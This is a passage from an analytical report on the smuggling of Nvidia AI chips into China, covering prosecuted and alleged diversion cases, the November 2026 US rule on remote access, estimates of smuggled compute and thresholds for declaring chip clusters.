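Huang told senators that smuggled computers contained Nvidia's chips, but he did not explain in detail how they were smuggled. Most public knowledge of the methods comes from criminal cases in the United States and Singapore, company records obtained by reporters, and interviews with brokers in China. This evidence varies in strength, since a guilty plea is an admission, an indictment contains only accusations, and a broker talking to a reporter may exaggerate. Epoch AI, which has compiled the main cases, cautioned in April 2026 that most of the allegations had not been proven in court.

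### Buyers who were not the real users

The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees, including a co-founder, of selling about $2.5 billion of AI servers to a company in Southeast Asia that was secretly passing them on to China. The indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1", but Bloomberg identified it as OBON, the Bangkok company mentioned earlier, according to Engadget. The servers were supposed to be for AI data centres in Thailand. Epoch AI estimates that they held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, for a total of 141,000 H100e.

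Company-1 allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers in total. Press reports often give this total as the amount smuggled, but prosecutors say only that "most" of the servers went to China through a network of brokers. They give a value only for the servers they say reached China in April and May 2025, which is $510 million. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the servers were diverted.

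The buyer's lack of space should have been the easiest warning to spot. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could neither store nor use the servers it was ordering. US officials told Bloomberg that OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Their figure looks about right. A B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts and an H100 at 700, so 80,000 chips, half of each, would draw 68 megawatts, excluding the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

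Nvidia responded that young companies often buy servers before they have a building. That might explain one early order, but not billions of dollars of repeat orders from a company that still had nowhere to put the first servers. A seller could supply honest startups by releasing each batch only when the customer could show that the previous one was installed and drawing power.

Epoch AI says BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors unsealed the indictment. In between, other suppliers who read only public records would have had no reason to suspect Company-1.

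Smaller cases involve the same kind of false statement about who would use the chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The orders were worth about $390 million and, Epoch AI estimates, covered some 15,600 H100s. US prosecutors in Florida alleged that a group had exported 400 A100s to China with the help of a company named Janford Realtor. The company had never dealt in property, which a supplier could have quickly discovered.

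All these sellers had recorded the name of a real buyer. A chip register would have contained the same name, so it would have helped only if someone had then checked whether the buyer still had the chips.

### Inspectors who were shown the wrong machines

According to prosecutors, Super Micro's compliance staff carried out inspections, but the conspirators allegedly moved labels from real servers to dummies and left the dummies to be inspected while the real machines went to China. Officials later released surveillance video of someone loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, Engadget reports.

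Reading the sticker on a box does not verify what is inside. If the inspectors had chosen a few dozen machines, had them switched on and compared the serial numbers inside the chips with the sales records, empty or outdated servers would have failed at once. This check takes longer and needs electricity at the site, so a buyer whose servers are still in a warehouse might have a genuine reason to ask for a delay. The inspectors could then seal the servers and come back.

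Even a careful inspection shows only where the chips are that day. A broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order on behalf of a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia, whose staff wanted to make sure that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nonetheless counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that were diverted, based on press reporting. If that is correct, either the visit came too early or the inspectors asked the wrong question, since an engineer checking whether a server is correctly installed may have no reason to ask whether it will still be there in a month.

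### Exports under false labels

Some smuggled chips are first sold in ordinary transactions inside the United States. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation. The Wire China points out that President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and that his announcement got most of the attention.

In this case, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in October. The Justice Department said that they and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using paperwork that disguised the goods and their destination. Epoch AI uses a figure from the plea agreement of 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, those chips would be worth about $55 million, roughly a third of the $160 million. Much of the rest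 may never have arrived, since the $160 million includes failed attempts.

In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the shipping papers described the chips as other equipment. Sellers don't need a licence to sell an H100 to a company in Texas, so these buyers avoided the questions that exporters ask. The first official record of the chips leaving the country was an export filing that the smugglers wrote themselves.

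Customs officers could catch this by opening the boxes, but they can open only a small share. A register of domestic sales could also expose it, because the Texas company would have to show what happened to the chips it claimed to have sold locally. The Chip Security Act would help less because it covers exported chips, and officially these had either never left the country or left as something else.

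Later in 2026, federal agents arrested another man, accused of smuggling servers containing $300 million of AI chips to China. The alleged value is nearly twice the total the Justice Department gave for Operation Gatekeeper.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. The company is under suspicion because the other 50,000 or so, about 37 per cent of its imports, were unaccounted for.

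A gap in the accounts is weaker evidence than an intercepted shipment. Some of the chips may have been in storage or on their way to a new site, and the catalogue may have been older than the import record. Epoch AI therefore starts its range for the number of chips Megaspeed diverted at zero, but assumes that at least half of the Super Micro servers were diverted.

Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls. Huang has also defended the company, though less firmly since October, when he claimed to have counted all its processors. On 1 December he told the House committees that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge", according to CBS News. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold the company and said he didn't know why the sales had stopped, but two days later he told the Senate about the failed inspections.

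If Nvidia really has found substantially all of the processors, it could settle much of the argument by giving investigators the serial numbers and locations. Investigators could then check a random sample instead of visiting every site. If 37 per cent of the chips were missing, a sample of seven serial numbers from the import records would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that the company couldn't produce. Investigators with the list and the right to inspect could therefore detect a gap of 50,000 very easily, though proving that only a handful were missing would take far more checks.

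The authorities took a long time to act. They opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American goods and should expect to be refused one. The listing means officials see a risk of diversion, but by early December no court had found that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

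When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, it left out Footnote 4, a designation it has used to extend such listings to goods made abroad. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will do almost nothing to keep Nvidia's chips from Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so Megaspeed would need a licence for them and would probably not get one. This second reading seems better, and it would limit the gap to weaker chips. Either way, the listing governs future purchases and does not help find chips that Megaspeed has already received.

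### Dealers inside China

Once a chip has crossed into China, its owner can sell it openly, because under Chinese law American export controls don't apply to a sale between two Chinese companies. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoke to 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock restricted chips. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

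Shipments range from a few chips in hand luggage to enough for whole server rooms. Epoch AI's list includes a college student who brought in six A100s and a broker who handled 4,800 H100s. The broker's chips cost about $180 million at the manufacturer's price and sold for $230 million. In another deal, servers with about 2,000 chips sold for $103 million, roughly twice their original cost. Epoch AI estimates that chips usually resell for one and a half to two times the original price, which leaves plenty of money to pay for forged papers and middlemen.

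The trade seems to have grown quickly when the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in about three months, and that the B200 was the most wanted model and the easiest to find. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of this. Super Micro's servers were popular with these dealers, and the $510 million of servers in the indictment allegedly reached China in the same period. Some of the machines the newspaper saw on sale may therefore be the ones that prosecutors say left Thailand, so adding the two figures together could count the same chips twice.

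Buyers may be planning on a larger scale than the dealers. Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 Nvidia processors that they could not lawfully import. Few companies would put up the buildings without some expectation of filling them, though the plans don't prove that the chips arrived.

No American register could follow a chip through this market, because the dealers have no reason to report their sales to it. The Chinese government could require them to report. An order for 200 H100s is well above the size at which the MIRI treaty would require an owner to declare a cluster, and the treaty would make the Chinese authorities responsible for finding such a cluster. At present those authorities have an incentive not to look, because the chips are useful and the people trading them illegally are breaking another country's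 law.

Serial numbers could still help investigators trace smuggled chips. Reporters have photographed such chips, and if a photograph showed a serial number, investigators could use the register to find the last owner to declare that chip, then check what else that owner had bought. This works only if the number matches the chip, and the label-swapping in the Super Micro case shows that a sticker may belong to a different machine.

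### Chips that stay put and serve someone else

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad, and those chips will pass every location check. Because nobody has diverted them in the ordinary sense, they should not be counted as smuggled.

For years American law appeared to allow remote use of controlled chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The agency reasoned that a cloud company selling computing power ships nothing to its customer, so there is no export to control.

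In October 2023 BIS extended its chip rules to exports anywhere in the world that were "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rules by having chips delivered to its own data centre in Singapore. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS repeated this position in guidance in June 2026. But BIS did not mention renting chips in the 2023 rule, and most of the industry assumed renting was still allowed.

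Southeast Asia's imports grew accordingly. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the world's top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review. Daniel Remler, who formerly led AI policy at the State Department, said he had never had a straight answer about how the region could absorb so many chips unless it was serving customers in China. The chips could reach those customers through smuggling or remote rental, and import statistics don't show which. A Malaysian company that imported 10,000 chips might be running all of them for a client in Shenzhen or might have sent half of them there.

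Smuggling chips and renting out their computing power remotely are substitutes. The National Law Review remarks that a company had little reason to smuggle chips into China if it could sell the computing power there, apparently without breaking the law. A rule against renting could therefore push some customers back towards smuggling.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS changed its position with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The agency released the rule in mid-November 2026, and it came into force on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes new restrictions on exports to overseas data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran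 and North Korea. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 750 H100s, or roughly 330 B200s in just over forty servers. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply more than this to such companies.

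Suppose a Chinese firm rents 500 H100s from a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and its Singaporean subsidiary rents another 400. The first contract comes to 7.9 million TPP, well below the threshold. The two contracts together come to 14.2 million, which is above it, so the operator's suppliers need a licence. The operator will discover this only if it finds out who owns the Singaporean company.

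For this reason the rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the restricted countries. It also covers access through an intermediary. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

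The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs permission, even if it took no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that capacity at separate sites counts together when the sites are "linked", meaning they share resources and work as one. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

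Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for any advanced AI chips, whoever will use them. According to the Federal Register text, these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt there if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

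#### Where the rule could fail

Megaspeed's finances show how a Chinese company can acquire an interest in a business without owning shares. In 2024 Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. A lender with a claim on every asset may have considerable influence, but a search of the share register would not have shown the loan. The Commerce Department put both Apex and Megaspeed on the Entity List. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

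A company could do serious work while staying under the threshold. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, and could match the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. A company might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centre operators, none of which would know about the others. A single large training run would be harder to organise this way, but the company could easily divide up experiments or the running of finished models. BIS would have to compare the operators' customer lists to notice.

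Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users, are exempt. BIS says they don't pose the same security threat. But the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, and the operator may have to rely on the customer to say which they are doing. Somebody would have to monitor how the chips are used to enforce the exemption properly.

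Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the authority to regulate renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. The government may also have been divided, since BIS's announcement says, unusually, that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS can reply that it is licensing the export and transfer of chips, over which its authority is clear, and that the customer's identity is simply a condition. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that have been in Johor since 2024.

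BIS goes further and claims that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since the 2023 rule. The National Law Review is sceptical, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past arrangements "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion. They could also make counting harder, because operators have a strong reason not to describe their old customers in detail if doing so may mean admitting to three years of violations.

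Katten and Holland & Knight both report that the rule also abolishes the Data Center Validated End User programme. Few companies had joined, but their inventory logs were the closest thing BIS had to a regular count of chips abroad. BIS could make the same logs a condition of the licences that Malaysian and Singaporean buyers now need. It could then run the kind of comparison that exposed the gap at Megaspeed, and would also have the customer records that the new rule requires.

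### Routes and the checks that could have caught them

| Route | Main example and its standing | Record defeated | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False end user | Super Micro servers sold to a Thai company (alleged) | Seller's record of who would use the chips | Proof of space and power before each new delivery |
| Substituted servers | Dummies with genuine labels, same case (alleged) | Site inspection | Switching machines on and reading the chips' own serial numbers |
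| Mislabelled exports | Hao Global, Operation Gatekeeper (admitted in a guilty plea) | Export filing | Opening shipments; a register that includes domestic sales |
| Imports missing from known sites | Megaspeed (suspected; the company denies wrongdoing) | Import record, with no matching count | Random checks of imported serial numbers |
| Resale inside China | Dealers and brokers (press interviews and documents) | Chain of custody after the last reported sale | Chinese sales records; tracing serial numbers found on the market |
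| Remote use | Chinese customers of data centres in Southeast Asia (widely thought lawful until November 2026; BIS disagrees) | Register of locations | Ownership checks and customer records compared across operators |

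## How many chips are unaccounted for

The smuggling cases known by April 2026 involved about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100e, and most of those cases rest on allegations. Any larger figure is an estimate. Researchers can add up all the chips sold and subtract those whose owners they can name, or start from the known cases and estimate how many remain undiscovered. The first method gives a much larger number, but most of the chips it counts have nothing to do with smuggling.

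### Chips without a named owner

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which makes hidden facilities possible.

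These figures are H100-equivalents (H100e), although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips can be lower or higher than the H100e figure. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI counts as 852,000 H100e because many were newer models. It takes almost seven of China's H20s to make one H100e.

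The breakdown describes the end of 2025, and the total grows quickly. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an earlier total of just over 15 million. Epoch AI last updated the underlying sales data on 24 November, so the present stock is larger than 20.2 million. Because the total counts sales, it includes chips that have since failed. It leaves out Nvidia's unsold inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and the products of smaller chip designers.

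Seven companies hold the 15.7 million. Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, hold about 14.3 million H100e, or 71 per cent of the world total. The other two are CoreWeave and xAI, which had about 550,000. All other owners outside China hold the remaining 3.36 million.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, at least dozens of neoclouds, including Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, may hold most of the Nvidia chips in the group. Many others belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States champion and private companies usually own. Nvidia got 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue from such projects in 2025 and named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main countries. Tesla is also in the group, although it told investors that it had 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of what each owner bought,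 but none of them is hiding, and an inspector with Nvidia's sales records could probably identify the owners of most of the 3.36 million fairly quickly.

Smuggled chips must be in the same group of 3.36 million. Nvidia's official sales (about 400,000 H100e), Huawei's output (about 700,000) and a small number of AMD chips already account for the 1.12 million for China, and Epoch AI assumes that no smuggled chips were wrongly credited to the seven named companies. If its central estimate of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the group.

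Outsiders know who owns most chips but can trace far fewer to a specific building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's search for large data centres had identified sites holding only 15 per cent of the world total, or about 3 million H100e.

The chip totals for the largest owners are also estimates. Epoch AI, for example, derives Microsoft's share from analysts' estimates of how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from Microsoft, and checks it against Microsoft's capital spending. An error of one percentage point in the five companies' combined share of the world total would change the unnamed group's total by 200,000 H100e. That is almost twice the gap at Megaspeed, so subtracting the five companies' chips from the world total cannot reveal even a smuggling operation as large as that gap.

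### Working outwards from the known cases

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country. Epoch AI modelled both ends of the trade, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China.

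Both models are Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers chose, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. Half of the results fall below the median, and the middle 90 per cent form the interval.

The diversion model starts with the 282,000 H100e in the known cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then reduces the total to allow for inaccurate reporting, assuming that about 80 per cent of what the sources allege is true (the range is 61 to 94 per cent). Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled computing power that has been discovered.

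A rough version of the calculation starts with three-quarters of the Super Micro servers (about 106,000 H100e), half of the Megaspeed gap (55,000) and the other cases (30,000), for a total of 191,000. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 153,000. If only a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, the true total is four times that, or about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

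The last step has by far the largest effect. Suppose that 200,000 H100e from the known cases really did arrive:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2,000,000 |
| 25 per cent | 800,000 |
| 60 per cent | 333,000 |
| 80 per cent | 250,000 |

Epoch AI puts this rate at 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. In the example, switching between the two ranges changes the lowest total by about 83,000 but does not affect the highest.

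Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median of about 25 per cent draws on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals. That reasoning is sensible, but two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the known total, so the rate depends heavily on whether there are other operations of that size. If the known 282,000 H100e were a quarter of everything smuggled, the undiscovered chips would equal six more Super Micro cases. They could also be spread across thousands of small deals, which reporters and prosecutors are much more likely to miss.

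Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. This seems too strong, because its own diversion model gives a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 180,000.

### Counting dealers instead

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI uses two ranges from the CNAS report on smuggling, 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips sold per dealer a year. The geometric means of the endpoints are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, which gives roughly 118,000 chips.

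Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without using a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that dealers and brokers handle 82 per cent of the trade (range 57 to 96 per cent), which raises the total in this example to about 144,000 chips. The total would be under 10,000 with the lowest values for dealers and sales, and about 2 million with the highest.

For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because reporters counted them less often that year. It also raises the maximum sales per dealer to an annual rate of 40,000 chips for the months when the H20 was restricted, to allow for a dealer as large as Gate of the Era. Over both years, the model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

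These inputs come largely from what sellers told reporters. A dealer may exaggerate his stock to attract customers, and two dealers may advertise the same servers. If a chip passes through two brokers, adding up their sales counts it twice. These errors would all make the estimate too high. But a dealer who supplies one large customer has no need to advertise and may never speak to a reporter, so the estimate may miss his sales.

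### How the two models become one number

In each simulation, Epoch AI averages one result from each model, giving more weight to the diversion model, which it trusts more because indictments give specific quantities. Despite this weighting, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000.

Epoch AI explains that this happens because both models produce a few very large totals. Suppose two models are each equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million, so each has a median of 500,000. Averaging every result of one with every result of the other gives nine values. Five of them are above 1 million because they include at least one 2 million, so the median of the averages is 1.1 million.

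Averaging the two models' results also narrows the interval, because a very high result from one is often averaged with an ordinary result from the other. This is reasonable if the models' errors are unrelated, but the two models share some evidence. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables, and the Financial Times's figures may overlap with the Super Micro case. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

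Even so, the estimate helps in judging Nvidia's claim that authorities and the press have found only "insignificant diversion". The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but about a third of China's. If the upper end is right, most of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025 had been smuggled.

### Estimates that borrow from each other

Two earlier estimates point to similar amounts. CNAS reached its median of 140,000 chips for 2024 by modelling two routes, one in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers abroad, and another in which front companies pose as cloud providers, buy large batches directly from server makers and send some of them on. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, added a simulation for 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own:

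| Period | Earlier estimate, H100e (90 per cent interval) | Epoch AI, H100e (90 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The two earlier medians add up to 415,000, but ChinaTalk's total is 452,000. ChinaTalk treated the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as 140,000 H100e, while Epoch AI allowed for about a third of them being slower A100s. Much of the remaining difference between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also comes from the mix of chip models. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumed.

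The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is much less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and as the starting point for 2025. Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for dealers and sales. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, and the two later ones also rely on the Super Micro indictment. That indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000, so the estimate is likely to change again when prosecutors bring the next large case.

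CNAS also tried to count the chips directly. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. They come from a different source than the newspaper interviews, but the sellers had the same reasons to exaggerate.

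Customs records are a more useful check because they don't depend on dealers or prosecutors. A September 2026 comparison, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, at the same price per H100e as in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of valuing goods or recording their origin, and some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. Some may also be the servers missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. The comparison makes a total of only 10,000 or 20,000 hard to believe, but it can't show whether 290,000 or 660,000 is more accurate.

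Records of individual shipments cover a tiny fraction of these amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is right, the 50 shipments account for about a thousandth of the total.

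### China's chip account

These estimates can go into the same kind of account that inspectors would draw up for any country. The figures below are in H100e, run to the end of 2025, and exclude AI chips that China owned before 2020.

| Entry | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
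| Smuggled imports | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Exports | Close to zero | No published range | Epoch AI |
| Retirements | No published estimate | 0 to 200,000 | Illustration: up to a tenth of the stock |
| Total before retirements | 2.0 million | 1.2 to 3.3 million | Sum of the entries |

The range for the total is wider than a 90 per cent interval would be, because the total would reach either end only if all the entries were at their lowest values or all at their highest.

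Lawful imports are the most certain part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue and designed special models for China. The largest group is about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. But before the October 2022 controls, Chinese customers could buy ordinary A100s, and researchers have to guess how many of the world's A100s went to them.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of domestic production, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon made most of the rest. This entry could be too high for two reasons. Epoch AI, the source of ChinaTalk's Huawei figures, assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, but says this may be wrong. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese chips always reach their advertised speed.

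ChinaTalk does not subtract retired chips from its count. China's A100s and A800s, which are among the oldest chips counted, come to about 100,000 H100e, so the total would fall by only about 5 per cent if all of them had stopped working.

Smuggling contributes the most uncertainty, with a range 1.3 million H100e wide, compared with about 540,000 for domestic production and 175,000 for lawful imports. Two inspectors who used different smuggling estimates could disagree about whether a declaration was complete, and neither could show that the other was wrong. If China declared 1.7 million H100e, an inspector who used ChinaTalk's median for smuggling would expect about 1.8 million and might be fairly satisfied, while one who used Epoch AI's would expect 2 million and suspect that 300,000 were missing.

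Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad should be counted in the countries where they are located, because counting them in both China's stock and Malaysia's, for example, would overstate the world total. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this its least certain figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives limits of 670,000 and 9 million, and describes the lower limit as more likely if press reports are accurate.

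### The demand-side count

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes both smuggled and rented chips. Nick Corvino also reached about 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. He and the colleague who made the first estimate compared notes only after finishing. ChinaTalk's later article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the result as 2.5 to 2.8 million.

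This agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between the smuggling estimates, because the second count doesn't start from chip sales. But the second count also relies on guesses, so the two may agree partly by luck. Its largest item for running models is business use, which Corvino puts at about 40 per cent of the American level, although companies in neither country disclose much about it. He is also unsure how much computing power surveillance and recommendation systems use, and warns that he may have missed whole categories.

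Even if the total is right, the estimate of smuggling could be wrong. A Chinese company that needs 1,000 H100e may use smuggled H100s, Huawei chips or a rented cluster in Malaysia, and its demand is the same in each case. Smuggling could be 300,000 higher and renting 300,000 lower without changing the total.

### China's official tally

A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations per second) at the end of 2025. A figure of 1,882 exaflops, attributed to the industry ministry, appeared in April 2026. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* argues that the gap between this number and Western estimates is too large for differences in method to explain, and that satellite images and export counts have missed a great deal of China's computing power.

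The gap mostly disappears once the units match. Chinese official figures for AI computing usually refer to 16-bit operations. An H100 performs 990 trillion of these per second, so 1,590 exaflops equals about 1.6 million H100s and 1,882 exaflops about 1.9 million. Both are close to the 2 million in the account above. If the official figures instead referred to 8-bit operations, they would equal half as many H100s, about 800,000 and 950,000. The gap would then reverse, because the official figures would fall below China's lawful imports and domestic production combined.

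The official tally is still weak evidence about smuggling. The government published these figures without saying which machines it counts, and local officials may report the capacity of half-empty data centres. The tally might well include smuggled servers running in Chinese data centres, but it doesn't show where any server came from.

A breakdown by model of the chips in Chinese data centres would help show how many were smuggled. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had not lawfully sold any H100s, H200s or B200s to mainland customers, so any in a Chinese data centre must have been smuggled. The Chinese government could probably collect these numbers from data-centre operators more easily than anyone in Washington can estimate them, but publishing them would show American investigators how many chips had been smuggled in.

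## How small a cluster would have to be declared

A government that collects chip counts has to decide which owners must report them. Published proposals set the threshold anywhere from 16 H100s to about 100,000. The right threshold depends mostly on which training runs the government wants to prevent and how many owners its officials can handle.

### From a limit on training to a limit on hardware

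Most proposed agreements limit the FLOP used in a training run, but a declaration rule needs a hardware threshold, measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. The same machines might do a tiny run this month and a forbidden one next year, so an owner couldn't tell from a FLOP limit whether to declare them.

A simple formula connects the two limits:

time = size of run ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

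If each H100 is rated at 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them do 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. The 10,000 undeclared H100s in the earlier example would reach 10^24 in about three days.

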